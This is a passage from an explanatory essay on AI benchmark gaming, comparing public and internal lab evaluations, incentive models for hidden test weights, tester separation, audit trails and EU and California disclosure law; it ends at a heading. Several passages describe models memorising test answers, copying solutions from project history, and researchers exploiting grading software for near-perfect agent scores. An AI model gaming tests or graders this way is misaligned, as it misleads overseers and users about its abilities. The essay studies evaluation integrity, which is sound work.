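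One objection is that labs differ in their budgets, training data and attitudes to gaming, so there is no reason to expect their scores to be equally inflated. Hardt raises this objection himself. ImageNet competitors generally trained on the same data, but language models train on huge collections that outsiders can't inspect, and a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt say that such preparation "is not a malpractice" but can distort comparisons.

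*CoEval* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers trained a tiny model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them and beat GPT-4o-mini, a far more capable OpenAI model. On new questions it scored 74% and lost its lead. Frontier labs are unlikely to do anything so crude, but the example shows that rankings can mislead when some models' scores are inflated more than others.

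Rankings can also go wrong without gaming. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds that two cybersecurity benchmarks rank the same ten models quite differently, although both test whether models can rate the severity of software flaws. Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings match, was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the benchmarks put about 65% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for reading and scoring answers. But a single dimension explained 95% of the variation in scores across the tasks in the audit, so the same models may broadly score well across benchmarks even if the order of close rivals differs.

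Launch announcements make close comparisons even harder. In September 2026, published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) doubts this ranking because the companies published so little about the harnesses, prompts and sampling they used.

Some recent evidence suggests that benchmark rankings are informative. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. Across 12 models, the benchmark's ranking correlated at 0.92 with the models' ranking on changes at real companies, and the two rankings agreed on which model was better in 89% of pairs. But leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73, and the differences between models on the real changes were not statistically significant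 overall (p = 0.07). The benchmark was also new, so labs had had little chance to target it. The result shows that a benchmark's ranking can carry over to real cases, but not that it will still do so after labs have competed on the benchmark for two years.

Refuting the ranking argument would require giving leading models a fresh test of the same ability and finding that their order changed by more than chance would explain. Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that this made rankings on different benchmarks agree more often. The remedy doesn't help a buyer who has only the published scores.

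The argument also doesn't hold for claims about progress over time. If every lab inflates its scores by five points this year and ten next year, each year's ranking will be correct, but the field will seem to have improved by five points more than it did.

### Hollow scores cost labs reputation and customers

A lab that sells access to a model needs customers to keep using it, so a misleading score should eventually cost it money. The AI Engineer (2026) page on Heiner's talk describes a cycle in which a company releases a model with impressive charts, people try it and are disappointed, and then they accuse the company of benchmaxxing. The slide uses Meta as the example. An anonymous commenter in jxmorris12's forum thread on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that, in research, methods that exploit a benchmark die out because other researchers try them on different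 tests and find that they don't work.

This restrains a lab only if customers notice the problem and leave, and the lab loses more than it gained from the launch. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day will notice quickly, but someone who consults a model twice a year about tax law may never find out.

Another, more basic weakness is that customers punish disappointing models, which aren't necessarily the ones with inflated scores. If Meta lost users after Llama 4, they may have left simply because competitors had better models. A lab with the best model could inflate its score by five points and its customers would still be happy. Reputation probably limits large exaggerations much better than small ones.

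The public may also forget quickly. In the forum discussion *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026), opened by Anon84, one commenter recalled the badly drawn charts at OpenAI's GPT-5 launch and complained that nobody was talking about them a month later.

One could test the reputational argument by comparing a lab's usage and revenue with its rivals' before and after someone exposes its gaming. If the exposed lab lost no more business than a lab with an equally good model and honest scores, that would count against the argument. Neither the account of Heiner's talk nor the forum comments include such figures. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on what customers ought to do.

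### Staff say they close loopholes and forgo higher scores

The same forum discussion began with a study by Berkeley researchers, who exploited flaws in scoring software to get near-perfect scores on well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. When one commenter wrote that AI companies want advertising copy and not legitimate benchmarks, an OpenAI employee posting as "tedsanders" disagreed and gave an unusually specific account from inside the lab.

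An OpenAI employee wrote in April 2026 that the company blocks searches that could turn up answers, closes loopholes and reads model outputs to catch unexpected cheating. The employee said OpenAI could report higher scores on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench that technically followed the rules, but chooses not to. The employee also named tricks a lab could use, such as testing 100 versions of a model or secretly tuning prompts, and wrote that "by and large what I've seen inside OpenAI is trustworthy".

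The comment deserves some weight because the employee conceded that mistakes happen in both directions, that OpenAI could hire more people to look for cheating, and that testing several models creates a bias that is hard to correct precisely. One grey area was when a model gets zero for asking a useful clarifying question. If the lab tells the model not to ask questions, it could be gaming the test or correcting a flaw in it.

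Part of the account can also be checked. The employee pointed to Anthropic's published report on its Sonnet 4.6 model, which describes using a model to flag possible contamination and scoring an answer as zero if human reviewers confirm the contamination. Still, the account comes from one person defending their employer, and even an honest employee of a large company sees only some of its work. Outsiders could challenge the account by rerunning OpenAI's models under the published settings and repeatedly getting lower scores, or by finding exploits in the transcripts behind the reported results.

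Even if everything in the comment is true, it is mostly about conduct during testing, while the critics mainly object to the training beforehand.

### Which scores to discount, and why new tests are still needed

People who hold this view would still discount a score near the maximum, because it no longer separates good models from better ones. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple statistical model of Epoch's data. In that model, a score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier would locate an AI model on Epoch's capability index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would leave an uncertainty of about four points. The post warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

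They would also discount small leads between scores from different set-ups, since even the choice of company hosting the model can change a result, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Scores on tests with many faulty answers deserve similar caution. Brand notes that when Epoch used AI to check its own FrontierMath benchmark, about a third of the problems appeared to be flawed.

New tests are needed partly because the best models eventually score too close to the maximum on old ones for the results to be useful. GPQA appeared in late 2023 and lasted about two years, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers it clearly saturated. Epoch suggests giving up at least one feature that made such tests convenient, like using only text or being easy to grade. For example, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step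 of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Another option is to use judges who already evaluate people's work, as Google did when it submitted a model's solutions to the graders of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Epoch's team also wants some tests to attract less attention. Burnham thinks ARC-AGI became "a bit bench-maxed" after labs began to focus on it. Epoch has a benchmark of chess puzzles, a skill labs presumably have little reason to train, and Burnham would like such tests to stay "moderately secret and not too high profile".

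## The case for keeping internal evaluations unpublished

Burnham would like some tests to attract little attention. A lab can go further and never publish a test at all. The argument for this is that researchers try out many changes to a model, and to know which ones helped, they need at least one measure that nobody inside or outside the lab gains by inflating. If a score appears in launch announcements, the marketing department wants it to go up. Test items published on the web can also leak into training data, and rivals can train on similar tasks. The lab should therefore keep the measure that guides its decisions private.

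A lab that publishes its scores but withholds the test questions avoids leakage, but its marketers still have a number to promote. A rival that trains on similar tasks does less harm, because it spoils only the comparison between the two companies' models. The lab can still use the test to check whether its own new model is better than its old one.

### What labs keep to themselves

*Intelligence Testing*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Schiefer in the magazine Asterisk, gives one of the fuller first-hand accounts of how Anthropic tested its models, though it is several years old, from the days of GPT-4. Bowman, who had helped create several well-known benchmarks, wanted a test that models hadn't already mastered, that tracked how useful a model would be to users, and that allowed comparisons between labs. He knew of none that did all three, so Anthropic combined public benchmarks with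 internal tests that came closer to real use.

For the internal tests, contractors chatted with an assistant that gave two answers at a time, and they picked the one they preferred. One answer might come from an old model and the other from a new one, and Anthropic turned the results into a score. Bowman called this "a somewhat blunt tool". According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), the company mainly relied on these comparisons for human evaluation, although they were slow and expensive and the results varied with the raters' motivation and skill at spotting flaws.

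Keeping these panels unpublished didn't make them independent of training because, as the interviewer pointed out, labs also train models on people's choices between two answers. A model that has learned to win votes from one group of contractors will probably win them from another, whether or not it has become more useful. Nicholas Schiefer, Bowman's colleague, said that flattery of people's political biases was something to watch for while a model learns from human feedback.

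Recent documents mention a wider range of tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a launch report on the model's abilities and risks, lists an internal suite of AI research tasks. They include training a language model, building a compiler and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic uses the suite to help decide which safety level a model falls under. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also refers to an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic changed the wording a day after publication so that readers wouldn't confuse the internal version with the public one.

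Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports some internal safety tests, but only as changes from an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had improved the tests since then, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. An advantage of unpublished tests is that the lab can fix a faulty checker the day someone finds it, without disrupting anyone else's comparisons. The disadvantage is that outsiders, and sometimes the lab itself, can't follow the results from one release to the next. Bowman said that Anthropic's internal tests were hard to compare across years as well as across labs.

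Mark Zuckerberg said in a 2025 interview quoted by Willison that Meta tries to guide its work by the value people report getting from its product, what they say they want, and what their behaviour shows they prefer. He thought public benchmarks often tested things that no normal person does in Meta's product. He had a reason to play leaderboards down, since he was also explaining why the released Llama 4 ranked low on a popular one.

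A secret test is least useful for finding out which lab is ahead. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model over the internet means sending the questions to its owner, who may record them. A lab therefore can't run its secret test on a rival's model without sending the rival the questions.

All this is good evidence that labs keep and use unpublished tests, but no evidence that those tests track real utility better than public benchmarks do. To show that, a lab would have to publish how well each kind of test had predicted its customers' experience.

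### Hidden weights

The idea that secrecy prevents gaming is much older than AI. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which parts of the syllabus the examiners would test, "thence making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes him and describes a modern case, in which *U.S. News* published the exact weights behind its American law school rankings. Some schools then cut their full-time intake to raise their median admission score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

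Ederer and colleagues extend Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. In their version, the worker has two tasks and dislikes risk. The employer can measure both tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier.

Suppose an evaluator wants a lab to improve at both coding and writing, and rewards progress in each. Gaining *x* points in coding and *y* points in writing takes ½(*x* + 1.25*y*)² units of effort, measured on the same scale as the reward. A point in writing therefore takes a quarter more effort than a point in coding, and each further point takes more effort than the last. If the evaluator announces a reward of 45 per point for either ability, the lab gains 45 points in coding and none in writing, because a point in writing earns the same reward for more effort.

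Now suppose the evaluator announces that, once the work is done, a coin toss will decide which ability counts. That one will pay 90 per point and the other nothing. The average reward is still 45 per point, but a lab that has worked only on coding has an even chance of getting nothing. If it dislikes risk, it will do some work on writing as insurance. Where the lab works on both, the model gives two equations:

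- *x* + 1.25*y* = 90 / 2.25 = 40
- *x* − *y* = ln(1.25) / (90*r*)

Here *r* measures how much the lab dislikes risk. The more it does, the smaller the gap between the two abilities:

| Reward per point | Dislike of risk (*r*) | Points gained in coding | Points gained in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published: 45 for each | any | 45 | 0 |
| Hidden: 90 for one, 0 for the other | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Hidden: 90 for one, 0 for the other | 0.0001 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
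| Hidden: 90 for one, 0 for the other | 0.001 | 19.2 | 16.7 |

In the last row, the lab spreads its effort almost evenly, although the evaluator still doesn't know which ability the lab finds easier. But total progress falls from 45 points to about 36. The lab also bears a new risk, and in the full model the employer has to pay the worker extra for accepting it.

Ederer and colleagues prove that hidden weights can beat every published scheme of the same simple type, for example when the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other. They also prove that hidden weights lose under any of several conditions. If the lab doesn't mind risk, it works only on coding, as the second row shows. If the evaluator knows that writing is harder, it can publish a reward 25% higher for writing, which makes the lab willing to work on both without hidden weights. If the two abilities are equally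 hard, there is no imbalance to correct. And if the evaluator cares mostly about total progress, it prefers 45 points of lopsided progress to 36 points of balanced progress.

The condition about risk is the doubtful one for frontier labs. First place on one famous benchmark may bring more attention than second place on two, and a lab that thinks so will willingly take the risk. A manager whose product has to work for everybody has more reason to fear a bad surprise. So the model probably describes a lab's product teams better than its competition for leaderboard places.

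### Randomness, and the temptation to drop it

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a simpler decision, whether to accept or reject. Suppose half the applicants for a course are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can fake the qualification at a cost equal to half the value of a place. If the evaluator accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake it. The evaluator can then no longer tell who is qualified and is right half the time.

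Suppose the evaluator instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Faking now raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is only enough to break even, so nobody fakes. The evaluator is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75% overall.

When everyone applies honestly, the evaluator could make the right decision every time by rejecting applicants who look unqualified. But once applicants expect that, they go back to faking. The scheme works only if the evaluator commits to it and keeps accepting applicants it knows are unqualified. Few labs would knowingly release a worse model half the time to discourage their engineers from gaming evaluations.

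Braverman and Garg think committing to a noisy measurement is easier than ignoring good information afterwards. They dismiss plain secrecy as "not a practical solution", partly because information leaks over time. Truong and colleagues apply Braverman and Garg's result to AI and suggest that a hidden test with changing items would supply the noise, since the same model could score differently each time.

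There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI benchmarks. First, in Braverman and Garg's model, faking never makes anyone better qualified, whereas targeting a benchmark often builds some real skill, so secrecy would discourage useful work along with the gaming. Second, Truong and colleagues describe research in which hiding the rule made decisions less accurate, particularly when the evaluator didn't know what people believed the rule to be. For example, a training team that wrongly guesses that a secret coding test is all in Python might neglect other languages.

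Both models hide the rule from whoever is being judged, and neither includes the public. In an internal evaluation, the lab's own training teams are being judged. If a lab withholds a test from the public but lets its engineers read it, the items stay off the web and out of advertisements, but the engineers can target the test as easily as a public one. So the theory of opacity supports secrecy inside the lab, which is a different policy from not publishing.

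### Separating those who train from those who test

The lab's own teams also have a motive to inflate scores. If an internal test decides which model the company ships, everyone who worked on a candidate wants it to score well. Campbell's law applies to any indicator that people use to make decisions, whether or not outsiders can see it. Any such measure gives somebody a reason to inflate it, so the lab cannot have what the original argument asks for, a measure that guides decisions and that nobody gains by inflating. It can only weaken the motive and remove the means of acting on it.

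People can also fool themselves simply because they hope for a good result. Anthropic reports that its researchers ran a public test of social bias and found that some models scored zero, meaning no bias. The researchers were optimistic until a colleague who had helped write the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. This is a good reason to have testers who aren't hoping for a particular result.

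The lab in the earlier example, which collects 200 bugs from its own code, could keep its test sound by giving the bugs to a small testing team whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. The team would run the test on machines that the training teams can't access. It would have to protect the models' answers as well as the bugs, since transcripts can end up in training data. The training teams would learn the total score and perhaps a breakdown into a few broad categories, but never which bugs the model had failed to fix.

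Engineers would also see the hidden test's score rarely, because each result they see makes the test slightly less useful as an independent check. Results for each bug across 300 trial versions would give them 60,000 passes and failures to guide their changes, whereas a total score at four milestones would give them only four numbers. For daily work, they would use other tests, which they could read and run as often as they liked.

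Under this arrangement, engineers can't fix weaknesses they aren't told about, so the testing team has to decide how much to reveal. Testers who work separately from developers may also underrate a model. Schiefer said that the people who best knew how to draw out the abilities of Anthropic's models worked at Anthropic, though nobody wants an auditor to be too close to the company. Anthropic had seen this problem when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested its models for dangerous abilities. Auditors usually share few details of their methods so that the company can't influence the result. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about their methods. Separating testers from developers within a lab could cause the same problem.

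### What is known about separation in practice

Google's first technical report on the Gemini models gives the clearest description of how a lab can keep evaluations separate from training. Google used "development evaluations" for "hill-climbing", which means making repeated small changes and keeping those that raise the score. The Gemini team designed these evaluations itself or took them from public academic benchmarks. A group outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations", usually at the end of a training run or other milestone, on data that Google kept strictly apart. Google's guidance for developers adds that only "high-level insights" from the assurance evaluations go back into training.

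But Google separated its assurance evaluations from model development for governance. Its guidance describes them as tests of safety policies and of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The Gemini report lists helpfulness, including how well a model follows instructions, under development evaluations, which the team used to improve the model. The argument about benchmark gaming calls for separating tests of usefulness from development, but the separation Google has described covers its safety tests.

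Later evidence is thinner, and the statements cited here are Google's descriptions of its own conduct. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without the usual safety report, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through development and assurance evaluations and that a report was "forthcoming". In the Gemini 3 Pro card, published that November, Google says that specialists outside the development team attack the model to find weaknesses and pass on high-level findings. The card's list of evaluation types, which Google says is incomplete, doesn't mention assurance evaluations.

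There is less evidence about other labs. When Bowman described Anthropic's preference tests, he mentioned no such separation, and he said that researchers there did some of the data work themselves. Zuckerberg discussed what Meta measures but didn't say who at the company sees the results.

The technical means of keeping evaluations confidential are improving. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August in which outside organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a small Gemini model on confidential benchmarks. Cryptography hides the questions from Google, so the company can't use them to improve later models. The pilot protects outsiders' tests, but a lab could presumably use similar methods to keep its own test items from its training teams.

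Someone would still have to check that the lab did so. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four independent assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. An assessor with that access could look up who had opened the test files and how many times.

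## The case for publishing evaluations or opening them to outside checks

The case for openness applies when a lab cites a secret test's result in public or promises to act on it. Customers and regulators then rely on a number they can't check, supplied by the company with the most to gain from it. A lab that uses the test only to choose between two training methods owes outsiders no explanation.

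### Scores that nobody outside can rerun

Launch announcements already include scores from companies' own evaluations. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test it called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had chosen or vetted the tasks. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding evaluation, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led an announcement with scores on its own CursorBench.

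Any of these scores could be wrong because of a fault in the grading script. If the benchmark were public, someone outside the lab could run the same model, get a different result and ask why. When a test is unpublished, only colleagues can raise such questions, as one did at Anthropic, exposing the misleading bias scores.

Secrecy also makes selective reporting harder to notice. Suppose a lab has 12 internal tests, and its new model beats the old one on seven and does worse on five. If the lab announces only four of the seven improvements, every number is true, but readers will think the model improved on every test. A lab can leave out public benchmarks too, but readers can notice the gap and run the missing test, which they can't do with an internal test they have never heard of.

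*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, recommends cryptographic commitments to stop this sort of selection on public leaderboards. A lab could adapt the idea to internal tests. Before the final results come in, it would publish a short code calculated from the list of tests it intends to report. It would publish the list later, and anyone could then recalculate the code to confirm that the list hadn't changed. This check wouldn't show that the tests were good, or that the lab hadn't tried them all before drawing up the list.

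Outsiders can also find faulty items, which are common. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended another public test of software work, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

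If a third of the Expert-SWE tasks were broken, only OpenAI could find out. It may have already run the same audit on its own test. But a lab has more reason to examine the tasks its model failed than the ones it passed, so an internal audit may mostly find the errors that lower the score.

Access to the items can also clear a benchmark of the suspicion that it gives away answers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) searched 199 bug reports and change requests from a coding benchmark for the names of the files that a model was supposed to find. It found at least one in 63 of them (31.7%), but also in 57 of 199 comparable reports from outside the benchmark (28.6%), because people who report a bug often name the file it is in.

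### When a release depends on the test

Secrecy matters more if a company has promised to hold back a dangerous model, because its own tests then determine whether the promise applies. OpenAI says evaluation results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It also says flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases", the arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

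In these tests, a lab can instead have an incentive to get a low score, since that lets it release the model sooner. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Unknown to the company, 30% of the tasks are broken and reject every correct solution. A model that solves 80% of the working tasks will score only 56%, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The company made an honest mistake, but the public has no way to discover it.

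A weak harness could produce the same result. If the company gives the model ten minutes per task and a real attacker would give it a day, the low score is weak evidence about the danger. Readers of the announcement would need to know at least the time limit to judge whether the company had kept its promise.

### Hiding the questions and publishing the design

Truong and colleagues think the choice between public and private tests is too crude. They propose keeping a benchmark's content private, to prevent leakage, and publishing its design, so that outsiders can judge what a score means. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the procedure for combining individual results into an overall score. The design is the construct the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that scores measure it.

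In the earlier example of 200 bugs from a lab's own code, the lab would keep the bugs secret. It would publish its definition of debugging ability, its method for selecting bugs, and any study of whether high-scoring models also fixed more bugs for customers.

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests with this ideal:

| Test | Hidden | Public | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the American college admissions test | Current questions | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | It was built for people, who can't memorise a test as a model's owner can record one |
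| Face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute | Test data, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, error rates and detailed reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| SEAL, leaderboards by the data company Scale AI | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad categories and general methods | Outsiders can't reproduce the results, and Scale AI also sells training data to labs |
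| Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models | Future prompts, which users write | Voting data, rules and the rating formula | Labs can optimise for the fixed formula, and some have tested many versions while publishing only the best |
| HELM, Stanford's suite of 42 scenarios | Almost nothing | Prompts, outputs, scoring scripts and known limitations | Anyone can train on the questions |

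The SAT comes closest. Its publisher, the College Board, has evidence that scores predict a result people care about, and AI labs mostly lack such evidence. The equivalent for a coding test would be a study showing that models with higher scores save programmers more time.

NIST's tests are credible in large part because the institute has no competing product. Scale AI does have a commercial interest, and the practice tasks it makes for clients may resemble its test tasks even if no item appears in both. Truong and colleagues see such conflicts of interest as a general risk when businesses run private tests. People raised the same concern when Epoch AI was slow to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

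The case studies illustrate the proposal but don't test it. In the comparison, the researchers rate organisations' trustworthiness as "high" or "moderate" on their own judgement, and they don't measure whether hiding content keeps AI scores from being inflated. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since scores in the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied stayed inflated even on new questions. Hiding questions prevents leakage, but a lab can still use a published design to work out what kind of practice tasks to buy.

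Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring. They count the scoring rule as content to be kept private, but elsewhere they list "scoring criteria" among the design details that a benchmark's owner should publish. This matters because many of the errors in SWE-Bench Pro were in the tests that graded the answers. A sensible compromise would be to publish the general rule, such as "the program must pass all the tests and may use any function names", and keep the tests private. Outsiders could then object to an unfair rule, though they still couldn't tell whether a particular test followed it.

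### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra's article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, proposes a norm that applies to public and internal tests alike: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score should publish the following with it:

- how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks, and which tasks they removed
- what the grading tests require that the instructions leave out, such as a particular function name
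- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some of the tasks are cleaner than the rest

The last item is probably the most useful. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks passes 587. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which makes those tasks easier to pass. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the solutions.

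A second score on the 482 sound tasks would show how the model performs when the grading is fair. But as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its overall finding without identifying the broken tasks, so anyone who wants that score has to repeat the review.

Labs have started to disclose some doubts about their benchmark scores. OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score because of evidence of memorisation, and an Anthropic footnote for Opus 4.7 says its memorisation checks flagged some problems in three SWE-bench tests. Ganhotra complains that the labs still report the scores. These disclosures are better than nothing, but a reader can't tell from an asterisk whether memorisation raised a score by half a point or by 20.

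A lab writes the audit trail for its own internal tests, so it could describe a careless review as a careful one. The trail would at least commit the lab to specific statements that a former employee or an outside assessor could contradict.

### What labs have to disclose by law

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of their evaluation strategies, including results, criteria and metrics. Providers may use public evaluation methods or others, so internal tests are allowed.

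But the Act doesn't give the public a right to read any of this. Providers supply the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

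The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply, and one of its appendices addresses the weak-harness problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that match what a potential attacker could do. These may include changing the prompts, the tools or the amount of computing the model can use during the test.

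California requires less detail but more public disclosure. Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

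California's law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) contrasts this public reporting with the EU's system of reporting to regulators.

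So an EU official may be able to see details of a test that the public can't, while a Californian can read a summary without seeing the test. Neither law requires a lab to publish its test items or explain to the public how it got an ordinary coding score, and most disputes about benchmark gaming concern scores of that kind.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of Senate Bill 53 as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving government the power to check it. California is still developing ways to check that evidence. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary when promoting the bill. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

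In November, California's governor announced recommendations to make independent testing mandatory throughout a model's training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations under the September law.

Certifying outside assessors won't fund their investigations. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's models using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. An assessor that depends on a company's generosity can't easily investigate a company that refuses to help, though the free credits don't mean METR's findings were biased.

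### What a lab can disclose without ruining the test

Labs have a reason to keep a test's questions and answers private, because once published they can enter training data within months and make the test useless. That reason doesn't apply to most of the other information outsiders want.

| What the lab publishes | What outsiders can check | Damage to the test |
|---|---|---|
| All items and answers | Nearly everything, including faulty questions | Severe, because of leakage |
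| Full transcripts of current tasks | Grading, and whether the model cheated | Severe, because transcripts reveal the items |
| The construct, the selection method and validity studies | Whether the test measures what the lab says | No leakage, but some help to anyone targeting the test |
| A few sample items | Whether the tasks are clear and realistic | Only the samples are lost |
| Error rates, time limits and number of runs | How far to trust the score | Very little |
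| Results and transcripts for retired items | Whether the lab graded those items correctly | Little, if the replacements aren't near-copies |

Publishing retired test items deserves more attention as a way to let outsiders check an evaluation. Suppose the lab with 200 bugs replaces 20 of them every three months and publishes the old ones, along with its model's attempts and the grades. Outsiders can then check the grading and run the same model again. If a third of the 200 bugs were broken, a random 20 would have less than a one in 3,000 chance of including no broken ones. If only 5% were broken, a random 20 would include none about a third of the time, so this method catches large problems much sooner than small ones.

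Bugs should be retired by public lottery so that the lab can't pick the cleanest ones. Outsiders would also have to use the model that the lab tested before publication, since later models may have trained on the retired bugs.

At Heiner's estimate of $15,000 for a good programming task, replacing 20 tasks every quarter would cost $1.2 million a year. Tasks made from bugs in the lab's own code should be cheaper. A frontier lab can afford either, but a university might not be able to.

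Some people would publish everything and deal with leakage by continually adding new items, which Truong and colleagues also describe. OpenAI tried something similar in 2023 with Evals, an open-source collection that anyone could add tests to. This works best when new questions are quick to write and easy to grade, and badly when a task takes an expert 60 hours to write, because a lab can train on the task as soon as it appears.

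Tests of dangerous abilities are the hardest case, because a detailed question about making a pathogen could help someone make one. A lab has good reason never to publish such questions, even after retiring them. It could still show them to a few vetted assessors, let those assessors run the model, and publish their estimate of how many questions were faulty.

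## How much scores fall on fresh or altered tests

If a score of 80% reflects ability, the model should also score about 80% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If it scores 70%, up to ten points of the original score came from something that doesn't carry over, such as memorised answers.

It is only "up to" ten points because the new questions may be harder:

fall in score = inflation of the old score + extra difficulty of the new test

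To separate score inflation from a difference in difficulty, a tester needs a test-taker that can't have prepared for either test. Suppose a model that finished training before the old test existed scores 60% on the old questions and 56% on the new ones. The new test is then about four points harder, so inflation accounts for about six points of the first model's ten-point drop. Koretz and colleagues made a similar correction when they tried out their rewritten school test in two other districts.

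Testers can write a fresh test, with new items that match the old ones, or an altered test, which changes some detail of each old item so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. Both catch leakage better than targeting, because practice on thousands of similar tasks also helps with the new items, so a lab whose score falls only slightly can still have gamed the original test.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

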